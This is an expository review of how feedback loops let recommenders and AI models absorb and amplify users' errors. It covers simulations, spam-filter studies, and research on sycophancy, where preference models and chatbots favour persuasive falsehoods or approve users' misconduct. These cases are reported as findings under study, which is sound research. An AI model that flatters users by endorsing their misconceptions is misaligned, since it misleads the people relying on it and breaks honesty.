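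In one version of the simulation, the researchers trained each recommender once, after 50 steps, and then ran it for 50 more. Similar users' choices overlapped slightly more than they would have under ideal recommendations, but this difference soon faded. In the other version, they retrained the recommenders at each of the last 90 steps. The overlap then kept growing without a matching benefit to users, except when the recommendations were random. Users who benefited less from the platform generally had choices that overlapped more with those of their nearest neighbour. Repeated retraining therefore did more harm than a single round, though the harm was that users made less enjoyable choices, not that they came to believe anything false.

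Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, started with about a million real ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 people. In each of 20 rounds, they trained a recommender, had simulated users pick films from its list with a preference for those near the top, and added those picks to the data with invented ratings. With all three recommendation methods they tried, the average popularity of the recommended films rose and the share of the catalogue that anyone saw shrank.

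Their explanation is simple arithmetic. If a dataset holds *D* ratings and users add *K* more for films whose average popularity is higher by θ, the average popularity in the data rises by *K*θ/(*D* + *K*). If each of the 6,040 users adds one rating to a dataset of a million, the average rises by only about 0.6 percent of θ per round. But as the average rises, the films recommended in the next round are also more popular, so the small increases accumulate.

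In the simulation, the recorded tastes of women, who were a minority of users, changed more than men's. Men had supplied three-quarters of the ratings, and over the rounds the women's recorded tastes moved towards those of the original, mostly male user base. Mansoury and colleagues point out that only the system's record changed, since the simulation could not change what anyone actually liked. The records of a few experts in an app used mostly by beginners might drift in the same way, but the simulation cannot test that because it had no right or wrong answers.

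### Simulations that measure error

Two recent simulations compare outputs with a correct answer, but in neither does the error begin as a user's misconception. In *EchoTrace*, Park, Lee and Lee (2026) studied recommenders that use a large language model, for example to write a profile of each user. They took records of films, books and local businesses, split the later part of each into five periods, and assumed in their main test that users consumed everything the system recommended. After each period, they retrained the system on the results.

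The language model made many mistakes from the start. When it inferred film viewers' personal details from their viewing history, it got 93 percent of occupations, 74 percent of ages and 25 percent of genders wrong. It called many users film critics, an occupation that is not in the dataset. A different system, in which a language model produced the recommendations directly, invented 4 to 13 percent of the items it recommended, depending on the dataset.

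These errors stayed embedded, with little amplification at most. The error rate for occupations stayed above 93 percent. The share of film viewers whom the language model classified as men rose from 85.9 to 86.8 percent, which Park and colleagues describe as further amplification. Even the errors' persistence is weak evidence of a loop, because a language model that writes new profiles in each period may simply repeat the mistake. The systems' preference for popular items did increase over the five periods.

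Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, examined how an unsupported conclusion can gain strength through repetition. In one example, a valve has a 65 percent chance of being open before anyone checks it. Ava, who was right in eight of ten earlier checks, measures it and reports that it is open. Under the study's assumptions, this should raise the probability to about 85 percent. Cleo then reads Ava's report and passes it on without checking the valve, so the probability should not change. Someone who mistook Cleo's message for a second, equally reliable measurement would raise it to 94 percent.

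The researchers fine-tuned two small language models to estimate such probabilities, then gave them a chain of eight messages that only passed on the original report and quoted the model's previous estimate. The two models' estimates moved by an average of 1.0 and 1.1 log-odds units, enough to turn 50 percent into about 73 or 75 percent. A training method that penalized any change without new evidence reduced the movement to about 0.1, which would turn 50 percent into 52 or 53 percent.

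They then closed the loop with simulated people. In each of three rounds, the model received its own estimate back as a report, along with one to three messages from people repeating it. People repeated the estimate more often when the model was more confident and when they trusted the model more. Without any new evidence, the estimates of the two ordinarily trained models moved by an average of 1.3 and 1.1 units, compared with 0.4 and 0.1 after the special training. This is the clearest simulated case of a system treating repetition of its own output as confirmation. But the loop ran within a single prompt and involved no retraining, a fixed formula represented human trust, and the copied messages were plainly labeled, as they seldom are in real conversations.

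### Remedies

Proposed remedies act on different parts of the loop, and the toy model gives a rough idea of how much the difference matters for a false belief. The table again uses *k* = 3 and *u* = 0.5.

| Change to the app | Wrong in the long run if 55% start out wrong | Wrong in the long run if 45% start out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 24% |
| It picks a fifth of its suggestions at random | 69% | 31% |
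| Half its training labels come from users who saw no suggestion | 67% | 33% |
| All its training labels come from such users | 60% | 40% |
| A quality check halves the odds of suggesting "wasp" | 29% | 23% |

Random exploration means occasionally showing people items that the ranking would not have chosen. Jiang and colleagues found that the best protection against extreme tastes was continuous exploration combined with a supply of new items that grows at least in proportion to time, so that the system never has to show any one item endlessly. But when they added a little noise to the system that had exact information about the user's interests, those interests became extreme faster, because chance turned up items on which interest could grow more quickly. Only larger amounts of noise slowed the process.

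A species app has less to gain from exploration than a video feed that gets new videos every day, because a hoverfly has only one correct name. In the toy model, random suggestions pull every group towards an even split, which hurts users who were mostly right. Exploration would help more if some users recognized the correct name when they saw it, but the toy model leaves this out.

Causal correction changes how the system learns from reactions without directly changing the suggestions. Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, note that developers usually pool the data from all rounds as if each round were independent, although earlier reactions determined what people saw later. Their basic correction weights each reaction by the inverse of the probability that the system would have made that suggestion. If an app shows "wasp"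 80 percent of the time and "hoverfly" 20 percent of the time, a reaction to "wasp" counts 1.25 times and a reaction to "hoverfly" counts five times.

This version works only if every possible suggestion has some chance of appearing. A more elaborate version relaxes that requirement by assuming that a user would react to the same item the same way at any time. In simulations, the method predicted users' preferences better than earlier corrections and made recommendations less uniform where the loop had narrowed them.

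Even a perfect correction would only recover what users think. If 60 percent of beginners would call a hoverfly a wasp however the app presented the choice, the corrected figure will still be 60 percent. The method's causal diagram also has no arrow from an earlier suggestion to a user's later opinion, so it leaves out persuasion, which is how a misconception would spread.

A simpler safeguard is to keep some data that the system did not influence. Park and colleagues repeated their simulation after replacing half of the recommended items with things people had really chosen. When users consumed only recommendations, one system's recall on the film data (the share of users' real choices that it recommended) fell by up to 6 percent over five periods. With the mixed data, its recall rose by 24 percent. The biases and made-up details were generally weaker but did not disappear.

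Human data can keep a system close to what people do, which helps most when the system causes the error. But if users already hold a misconception, their data will contain it. This is why, in the toy model, an app that learns only from people who have seen no suggestions still ends up with 60 percent wrong labels, more than the 55 percent of people who started out wrong.

In *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You*, Stray (2023) argues that feedback loops in software that selects material for intelligence analysts would bias both the information agencies collect and their analysis of it. Stray cites former intelligence officer Paul Pillar's account of policymakers repeatedly asking agencies to investigate the same few topics. The number of resulting reports made those topics seem a bigger part of the problem than they were. To obtain a signal that does not depend on what users engage with, Stray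 proposes asking people to evaluate the analytic quality of the system's recommendations and using those evaluations to correct it.

Facebook has tested a similar intervention on a different problem, videos with borderline nudity. Kalimeris and colleagues selected people for whom such videos made up more than a quarter of what they saw in a week. For about 37,000 of them, the company multiplied the videos' scores by 0.1, using a classifier that assessed the content rather than viewers' reactions. Over three weeks, these people saw progressively less of this content than a control group of the same size, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2 percent. The trial did not measure whether anyone's preferences had drifted beforehand, but it suggests that an operator can demote engaging content without reducing overall engagement.

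A quality signal is the only change in the table that turns an amplifying loop into a correcting one, because no other change adds information about the right answer. It works only if the evaluators know more than the users. Professional analysts may be able to judge the quality of a report, but if an app asks beginners to rate the accuracy of its suggestions, their ratings will reflect the same misconception.

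### How much depends on the simulated users

Simulations can show that a loop is possible and which conditions would make it worse, but not how strong it is in practice, because the programmer decides how users behave. In the toy model, an uptake of 0.1 produces almost no amplification, while an uptake of 0.5 produces a rise from 55 to 76 percent. *EchoTrace* set uptake at 100 percent in its main test, which it describes as a stress test. Measuring uptake requires experiments with people.

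Researchers can draw opposite conclusions from the same simulation depending on how they analyze it. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated shopping and music listening using records from Amazon and Last.fm. They varied the probability that a user would choose from the recommended list rather than independently. At the end of the simulation, users who relied more on recommendations seemed to have more varied habits. When the researchers instead held reliance constant and tracked choices over time, each user's choices became less varied with every recommender tested.

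The rule for independent choices may have contributed to that decline. Simulated users who ignored the recommendations drew 40 percent of their options from the most popular items overall, 40 percent from those they had chosen most often before, and only 20 percent from unfamiliar ones. Greater reliance on recommendations mainly changed how varied users' choices were at the start, and had less effect on how that variety changed over time. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the narrowing came from the recommender and how much from the habits the researchers gave the simulated users. Barlacchi and colleagues cite earlier work in which replacing one standard model of human choice with another significantly changed the predicted diversity.

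## Measurements of how often people approve wrong answers

A feedback loop can embed a misconception only if users approve answers that contain it. Some researchers have measured how often they do by showing people a true answer and a false one side by side. Others have studied the votes and complaints of people using chat assistants for their own purposes.

### Persuasive falsehoods against corrections

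In an early test, reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that sound can travel through a vacuum. About half came from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and from a podcast about nutrition myths. GPT-4 drafted the rest, and one of the researchers checked them. The team sorted the statements into eight levels of difficulty by how likely Claude 2 was to call each one true.

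In each test case, a user states the misconception and asks for a comment. The researchers prepared three replies:

| Reply | Content | How the researchers produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Bare correction | "I don't think that's right," or similar, with no reason | Wrote it by hand |
| Explained correction | The belief is wrong, and here is why | Asked a model to refute the belief |
| Persuasive falsehood | A convincing case for the belief | Asked a model to deceive subtly and kept the best of 4,096 attempts |

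The researchers first tested the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. A preference model is trained on choices between answers, made in this case by both people and AI, and developers use it to score new answers during training. For 95 percent of the misconceptions, it scored the persuasive false answer above the correction without an explanation. It usually scored the correction with an explanation above the false answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the false answer higher 45 percent of the time.

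The 95 percent figure is weak evidence of a preference for falsehood, because the bare correction gave the user no information. The comparison with explained corrections is fairer, and it is the only one that Sharma and colleagues asked people to judge. Five crowdworkers judged each pair, for a total of 1,330 comparisons, and were told not to look anything up. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the difficulty rose. The paper plots these choices without stating the percentages.

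Choosing the most convincing of 4,096 attempts to deceive probably made mistakes more common than they would be with everyday answers. But the crowdworkers were judging somebody else's misconception, which probably made mistakes less common than among real users, who would be judging answers that agreed with their own. The difficulty levels are based on how likely Claude 2 rated each statement to be true, not on how plausible people found it, and Claude 2 gave 84 percent of the statements less than a 5 percent chance. The hardest group includes debatable claims, such as "we are in the midst of a sleep loss epidemic", so crowdworkers who sided with the user there were not always plainly wrong.

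A preference model that is wrong only some of the time can still often pick false answers when it chooses among many. In one test, a preference model picked the best of 4,096 replies from a model told to deceive. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75 percent of its picks supported the falsehood. A perfect judge would have reduced this to about 25 percent, the share of cases in which none of the replies was truthful.

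### Agreement in ordinary preference data

Developers mostly train on comparisons between ordinary answers, not between a correction and a deliberate deception. Sharma and colleagues therefore also analysed 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of the crowdworkers' choice. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points. The analysis did not distinguish agreeing with a user's mistake, which is a fault, from agreeing with a sound statement.

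In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) separated appropriate from inappropriate agreement. They used a language model to grade each exchange in two stages. It first gave each of the user's claims one of seven labels, including valid, contested, unsupported and invalid. It then rated the assistant's reply on a seven-step scale of agreeableness, from a strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). Agreement counted as inappropriate only if the reply failed to challenge a claim that called for correction. For example, it would be inappropriate to agree with a user that every banded insect is a wasp, but not that flies have two wings. The grader matched the majority of human labellers on 275 of 299 examples.

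The researchers graded 41,783 instances from three datasets. Besides HH-RLHF, they used Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models, and Community Alignment, for which people in five countries chose among four answers. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

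| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both answers were equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer was less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

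Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that preferred answers were more likely than rejected ones to contain inappropriate agreement, but only by 2.3 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. Ties were the most common result, the gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, and results for invalid claims differed between datasets. If sycophancy arose simply because people reward flattery and models learn to supply it, the preference for agreement should appear everywhere and be clearest where the user is wrong. The researchers conclude that this common account is too broad and that the pressure comes from particular mixtures of claims, users and instructions to annotators. In a separate experiment, giving models a profile of the user, which involves no votes, had a larger effect.

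These numbers are good evidence against a universal taste for flattery, but they are less reassuring about corrections. In 80 to 87 percent of pairs, either both answers inappropriately agreed with the user or neither did, so the choice could not reward a correction. In the remaining pairs, the published shares imply that people chose the inappropriate answer 58 percent of the time in HH-RLHF, 55 percent in Chatbot Arena and 50 percent in Community Alignment. Someone who could recognize the error and cared about it would have chosen that answer much less than half the time. The figures show that an assistant gained almost nothing, on average, by correcting the user. They do not show that people liked the error, because the two answers also differed in length, style and much else.

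Some results suggest stronger effects for particular claims or annotators. Chatbot Arena's gap of 23.4 points on invalid moral or interpersonal claims is larger than its gap on valid factual claims. Community Alignment's average gap is small, but among its American annotators the gap on invalid factual claims, the category closest to a misconception, was 10.1 points across 375 comparisons. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still train a model to agree in general.

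The grading is uncertain. When the researchers repeated it with two other models, the overall gap stayed positive in every dataset, but any two graders' labels for inappropriate agreement differed on 22 to 29 percent of responses. Random grading errors would shrink the measured difference between preferred and rejected answers, so the true gaps may be somewhat larger.

### Advice about the rater's own conduct

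Users may find agreement more attractive when the question is whether they behaved badly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested this in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined they had written a post on a Reddit forum where readers had judged the author to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that sided with either the author or the forum. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done.

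Participants rated the quality of the approving replies about 9 to 15 percent higher. In the two experiments where the paper gives percentages, they also trusted the approving AI 6 to 9 percent more and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again for similar questions. A developer who trained a model on these ratings would reward replies that contradicted the forum's consensus.

However, the disapproving chatbot in the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the difference in ratings may reflect a dislike of being condemned. The experiments had no neutral condition because participants often read neutral replies as approval. In the third experiment, no one had established that the participants were in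 the wrong, since the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts. That experiment therefore measured how much people liked agreement, and only the other two measured approval of an answer that most judges had rejected.

Participants did not seem to notice that the approving chatbot was biased. In the preprint, they mentioned objectivity about as often after talking to it as after talking to the disapproving one. If users mistake agreement for impartial judgment, they may rate the answer highly in good faith.

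### Complaints and praise in chat logs

Most chat assistant users never rate an answer, so researchers also look for reactions in what users type next. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, had a model sort 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. It classed 82 percent as neutral, 17 percent as negative and 1 percent as positive. A developer who learns from such logs therefore learns mainly from complaints, so it matters whether people complain about errors or about being contradicted.

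*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on this point. It uses WildChat conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated. The main sample contained 1,777 conversations in which the user replied. A language model judged whether the assistant's position was correct and whether the user's next message disputed it or insisted on the user's own view.

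| Share of users who pushed back | Assistant was correct | Assistant was incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant challenged the user | 19.3% | 23.8% |
| Assistant endorsed the user's position | 7.2% | 12.2% |

Users objected somewhat more often when the assistant was wrong, but whether it disagreed with them mattered more. They objected 19.3 percent of the time when it correctly challenged their beliefs and 12.2 percent of the time when it mistakenly endorsed them. On these figures, training an assistant to avoid complaints would teach it to endorse false beliefs rather than correct them.

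The result is exploratory, and the two kinds of conversation differed in topic and length. In a sample of the challenges relabelled by a second model, users had objected to 14 percent of the correct ones and 27 percent of the incorrect ones, a much clearer response to error. But they still objected to correct challenges about as often as they had to mistaken endorsements in the main sample.

Huang also had a GPT-based model play the user in the same conversations. The model disputed 58 percent of the assistant's mistaken endorsements, so it often argued against the position it was supposed to hold. An experiment that used this simulator for feedback would greatly overestimate how often users catch an assistant's errors. Other simulators responded to disagreement more like real users, but several were also more sensitive to correctness.

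A few misdirected complaints can strongly affect a preference model if they all make the same mistake. Peng and colleagues found that some users complained when an assistant had rightly refused a sensitive request. Their filter corrected about 572 such cases in a dataset of roughly 186,000. A preference model trained on the corrected data rated a proper refusal as the better answer 90.4 percent of the time, compared with 28.5 percent for one trained without the correction. Refusals are rare in these logs (fewer than 1 percent of the WildChat responses that Liu and colleagues sampled), so the complaints were probably a large part of the model's training data on refusals. These users may simply have wanted the answer, without holding any false belief, but a misconception about a rarely discussed subject could have the same effect.

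The same study is also good evidence for ordinary users' feedback. The larger of its two preference models, trained on filtered feedback, scored 65.6 percent on a test of factual correctness. The best of eight conventionally trained models scored 64.4 percent, although several of them were much bigger. With the amount of data held constant, feedback from ten times as many users produced a better model, as one would expect if many of the users' errors were random. However, the filter was a capable language model, so users did not supply all of the judgement.

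Less filtered feedback has given less consistent results. Liu and colleagues trained two small models to favour the kinds of answers that users had praised and avoid the kinds they had criticized. On a benchmark of difficult user requests, Vicuna's score fell from 26.0 points to 24.3 when it was trained on feedback from WildChat, and to 21.3 when it was trained instead on feedback from Chatbot Arena's site. Mistral's score rose from −19.0 to 11.7 with the WildChat feedback but barely changed with the Chatbot Arena feedback.

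### Lay judgement compared with expert judgement

Lay people's votes contain information about accuracy. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured how strongly Chatbot Arena votes favoured various traits. Factual correctness scored 0.11, just ahead of confident statements at 0.10 but behind structured formatting at 0.17 and length at 0.16. Admitting uncertainty counted slightly against an answer. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which analyses about 137,000 votes from a French government-backed arena, cautions that arena rankings measure preference and do not directly measure accuracy.

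Statistical models of these votes can also assume that misconceptions have no effect. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) treats a vote as depending on an answer's accuracy, its style and the model that wrote it. In its equations, a less accurate answer is never better if everything else is equal. This assumption is reasonable for most users, but it leaves out beginners who prefer an answer because it repeats their own mistake.

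Direct comparisons suggest that lay preferences are better than chance but far from perfect. For *Search Arena* (2025), three experts reviewed 100 votes on AI answers that drew on web searches, and agreed with the users on 68 percent of the votes that were not ties. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people's preferences matched an automated score of correctness in 41 of 57 comparisons, or 72 percent. An average of around 70 percent could still include a group of questions, like the hoverfly photographs, on which most people are wrong.

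Researchers have tested lay crowds against professionals more thoroughly on news. In *Scaling Up Fact-Checking Using the Wisdom of Crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) asked 1,128 Americans to rate the accuracy of 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. The participants saw only each article's headline and opening sentence, whereas three professional fact-checkers researched every article. The average rating from a small crowd with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans agreed with the professionals' average about as well as the professionals agreed with one another.

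In *Moderating with the Mob* (2021), Godel, Sanderson and colleagues had ordinary people and professional fact-checkers evaluate 135 popular news stories within 72 hours of publication. Neither simple voting rules nor machine-learning models built on the crowd's answers identified false stories as well as the professionals did.

The studies used different tests, which probably explains part of the contrast. Matching the general pattern of professional ratings is easier than correctly judging which individual stories are false, and readers of a new story have had little chance to see it fact-checked. The political balance of the first crowd also matters. If Democrats and Republicans err in opposite directions, averaging their ratings cancels much of the error, but balancing the parties doesn't help when members of both get the same fact wrong. People who knew more about politics agreed more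 with the fact-checkers in the first study, and crowds limited to such people performed best in the second.

Few studies of AI feedback record how much the raters know about the subject. Sharma and colleagues counted how often each crowdworker chose the truthful answer but did not test their prior knowledge, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not compare informed with uninformed annotators. Cheng and colleagues measured knowledge of AI by the number of AI models a participant had heard of, which does not measure their judgement in a personal conflict. The large studies therefore show what users in general approve, but not how much more often novices approve wrong answers than experts do.

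The studies that consider expertise are small or concern a narrow task. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked the facts in 50 conversations and found 12 responses that made factual claims, 9 of which had at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, and in two cases the user picked the option with the most mistakes. Another user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the assistant until it invented something. These are anecdotes, but they fit the idea that users need to know a subject to catch plausible errors about it.

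Novices' judgements may also be less consistent. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), experts and lay people rated how AI replies offered emotional support. Agreement between experts ranged from 0.40 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect, while agreement between lay raters ranged from 0.08 to 0.27 on a slightly different measure. This low agreement suggests the lay raters' errors were largely random, though they may also have shared a small bias.

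*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) had experts assess long AI answers to research questions, some within their specialism and some only close to it. The experts then reviewed cases where an AI judge had disagreed with them, and could see the judge's reasons. They switched to the judge's verdict significantly more often when the question was outside their specialism, and more often treated the disagreement as a matter of opinion when it was within it. The judge also agreed more closely with the less specialized assessments, so a developer who checks such a judge against moderately informed people may overestimate its accuracy.

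## Experiments that train a model on fallible human judgements

A mistaken approval affects other users only if a model learns from it. The model may then copy the mistake, average it out because most other judgements contradict it, or learn to produce more of whatever persuades people to approve wrong answers. Researchers have observed all three outcomes, and one experiment also tracked a bias from people to a model and then to other people.

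### From people to a network and back

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people arrays of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. The faces came from 50 blends between a sad and a happy expression. The researchers numbered the blends in order and averaged the numbers in each array to find the correct answer. Each person judged 100 arrays, half of which were more sad. Participants called 53 percent of the arrays more sad, and 63 percent of their answers were correct.

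The researchers trained a neural network on all 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new arrays, half of which were again more sad. The network classified 65 percent of the new arrays as more sad. When they trained the same network on the correct answers, it was right 96 percent of the time and had almost no bias, so the bias in the first test came from the participants' answers and not from the network's design.

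A new group of 50 people then judged 150 arrays alone and called 49.9 percent of them more sad. In the next 300 trials, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer to the same array and could then change their own. They changed it in 33 percent of the cases where the network disagreed. In a separate test, people who reconsidered their answers without seeing anyone else's changed 4 percent of all their answers.

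The participants' first answers also changed, even though they gave them before seeing the network's judgement of the array. They called 50.7 percent of the arrays more sad in the first of six blocks and 61.4 percent in the last, with an average of 56.3 percent over all 300 trials. Copying cannot explain this rise, so the participants had learned a bias that they did not have at the start. Similarly, a beginner who uses a faulty identification app might begin to see wasps in photographs that the app has not yet named.

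People had also been losing this bias without help. The first group called 57 percent of arrays more sad in their first block but only 52 percent after that. The network was trained on the early and late answers together, so it reproduced an error that people were already correcting with practice, and people who had just lost the bias picked it up again from the network.

### How 3 points became 15

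To find out why the bias grew, Glickman and Sharot retrained the network on labels with different amounts of random error. In the table, bias is how many percentage points the share of "more sad" answers is above 50 percent.

| Training labels | Correct labels | Bias in the labels | Network's correct answers | Network's bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0 | 96% | 1 |
| Correct answers, with 3% switched to "more sad" | 97% | 3 | 94% | 3 |
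| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 | 66% | 15 |
| Random answers with a slight lean to "more sad" | 50% | 3 | 50% | 50 |

As with the blurred insect photographs, the effect depends on how well the pictures predict the labels. The faces predicted the nearly correct labels well, so favouring one answer did little to help the network match them. The faces could not predict the random labels at all, so the network matched those best by always answering "more sad". The participants' answers fell between these extremes.

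The network's answers were also slightly more accurate than the participants' answers it was trained on, at 66 percent compared with 63 percent. It had averaged out some of their random mistakes but amplified the mistake they shared. An operator who checked only overall accuracy would have seen an improvement and missed the amplified mistake.

The noise test suggests that a small bias would grow more in a model trained on novices' answers than in one trained on experts', even if novices are no more biased, because they probably make more random mistakes. Glickman and Sharot did not measure expertise, so this is an inference from the table. The effect of noise may also explain why Epping and colleagues' blood-cell networks inherited a bias without enlarging it, since combining nine users' labels would have removed much of the random error before training.

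### People in place of the network

The researchers repeated the procedure with people instead of the network. Fifty participants studied 100 arrays along with the first group's answers, then judged ten new arrays alone. They called 54.8 percent of the new arrays more sad, which was not significantly different from the first group's rate. Another 50 people then worked with these participants' answers. Their bias did not change significantly. They answered "more sad" 51.5 percent of the time, compared with 50.6 percent at baseline.

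The human partners in this comparison were much less biased than the network, and participants may also trust a computer more than a stranger. To separate these effects, Glickman and Sharot tested two more groups of 50 and misled them about the source of the answers.

| Real source | Source the participants believed in | Changed their answer when the source disagreed | "More sad" answers, first to last block |
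|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 32.7% | 50.7% to 61.4% |
| Network | Another person | 16.8% | 50.5% to 55.3% |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 49.0% to 54.6% |
| People | Another person | 11.3% | No significant change |

Whether people immediately changed their answers in response to a source depended mostly on how it was labelled. They did so about a third of the time when they thought the source was an AI, whether or not it was. The slower change in their initial answers depended on both the label and the source's answers, and was largest when a biased network was correctly labelled as an AI.

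In *The AI behind the curtain*, Collins (2026) criticizes experiments across the field that disguise the source of advice. Their results hold only if participants believe the label, even when the answers suggest it is false. Many participants also take part in repeated studies and learn from the debriefings that researchers deceive them. This objection weakens the evidence in the two middle rows of the table but not the first, where participants knew they were working with a real network.

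### Accurate systems and other tasks

In a second experiment, 120 people estimated the percentage of moving dots that were travelling to the right. They worked with three algorithms that the researchers had programmed by hand. One was always correct, one gave estimates about 25 percentage points too high, and one made random errors that were just as large on average.

With the biased algorithm, people's own estimates were 2.7 points too high on average, compared with 0.6 points when they worked alone. The random errors did not shift their estimates significantly in either direction. The accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. In follow-up studies with 50 people each, longer exposure to a single algorithm produced larger effects. The biased algorithm led to a bias of about 5 points, and the accurate one led to an improvement of about 3.6 points. People can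 therefore learn corrections from a system as well as errors. Even after longer exposure, they took on only about a fifth of the algorithm's bias.

Participants reported that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two effects were equally large once the researchers put them on a common scale. If users underestimate how much a faulty system has influenced them, asking them will not reveal the problem.

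The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When the researchers prompted it for photographs of a financial manager, 85 percent of the results showed White men. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, looked at some of these images, and then chose again. The share who picked the White man rose from 32.4 to 38.2 percent. Among people who saw abstract patterns instead, the share went from 28.4 to 27.3 percent. The experiment shows that a commercial system can influence judgement, but nobody trained it on the participants' choices, and the question had no definite right answer.

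Follow-ups within the paper reproduced the later experiments' main results. The closest independent work tests only how a system affects people. Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, ran four experiments with 782 people who formed first impressions of characters. Recommendations that fitted gender stereotypes increased participants' stereotyping, and recommendations that contradicted the stereotypes reversed it. Glickman and Sharot left open how long such effects last. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026) reports that people kept making a biased system's errors after it was gone, though less so if they had been warned.

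The face experiment remains the most complete laboratory test of the loop, but nobody trained a new network on the second group's answers, so it is unknown whether the bias would have kept growing or levelled off. The error was also a slight bias in split-second perception, which differs from a misconception such as the belief that every banded insect is a wasp. A person can give reasons for that belief and look it up, but participants could do neither for their impression of 12 faces seen for half a second.

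### Spam filters and mistaken reports

Email filters offer an older and more practical test, because many learn from messages that users mark as spam. In standard competitions, where filters train on perfectly accurate labels, the best ones make almost no mistakes. In *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback*, Sculley and Cormack (2008) found that mistaken reports could harm leading filters or even break them. Modified filters performed well when the wrong labels were spread evenly at random, but still had difficulty with the errors that real people made. The theory of label noise predicts this pattern, since real mistakes tend to cluster on particular kinds of messages.

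Cormack and Mojdeh report in *Autonomous Personal Filtering Improves Global Spam Filter Performance* (2009) that users typically mislabel 5 percent or more of their messages, and that filters designed to tolerate such errors make far fewer of them than the users whose labels they learn from. In tests on two streams of email, a personal filter trained only on user feedback clearly outperformed three leading general filters that did not use that feedback.

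In another test, which used no user feedback, they trained a personal filter on the decisions of a general filter, including its mistakes, and the personal filter made fewer errors than the general one. A model can be more accurate than its training labels if the errors in those labels follow no pattern that the model can learn.

Label errors can also distort measurements of a spam filter's accuracy. Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, consider it reasonable to train filters on labels that contain users' natural errors but warn against using such labels to measure accuracy. If users have mislabelled 5 percent of the test messages, a perfect filter will appear to be wrong 5 percent of the time.

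Some spam reports that look like mistakes reflect differences in taste. *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (2008) studied messages that one person might reasonably want and another might consider spam, such as a shop's newsletter. Even the best possible filter performs poorly on this mail unless it takes each user's preferences into account. Estimates of user error in spam reporting may therefore be somewhat too high, and a filter that "corrected" every unusual report would sometimes override a legitimate preference.

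### Ratings from one person at a time

Averaging works best with many judgements, but some systems have only one user to learn from. In *The Human in the Infinite Loop*, Ou, Buschek and colleagues (2022) built such a system for 3D artists, who often need to remove as many polygons as possible from a digital object without spoiling its appearance. The system produced four simplified versions of an object. The artist rated each from 1 (terrible) to 5 (excellent), or 0 if its shape was faulty, and the system used the ratings to choose settings for the next four.

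Two professional artists used the system for three months. In 415 of their 549 sessions, they stopped after the first round, before the system had learned anything from them. Only 16 of the other 134 sessions ended with a satisfactory result. Twenty people, 16 of whom had no experience of 3D modelling, then used the system in a laboratory. They were satisfied at the end of 97 of their 200 sessions. Average ratings rose significantly in only four of the 79 sessions that lasted at least four rounds.

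The artists' ratings help explain the failures. One artist gave two identical versions of a head a 4 and a 1 in the same round, and later admitted to a habit of giving one terrible rating each time. The other gave a 5 to a wheel that was broken at the back, having seen it only from the front. The artists' aims also shifted partway through a session, and earlier results affected how they judged new ones. The system's learning method assumed that each user had one stable preference, so contradictory ratings moved it back and forth, and it neither settled on the user's errors nor averaged them out.

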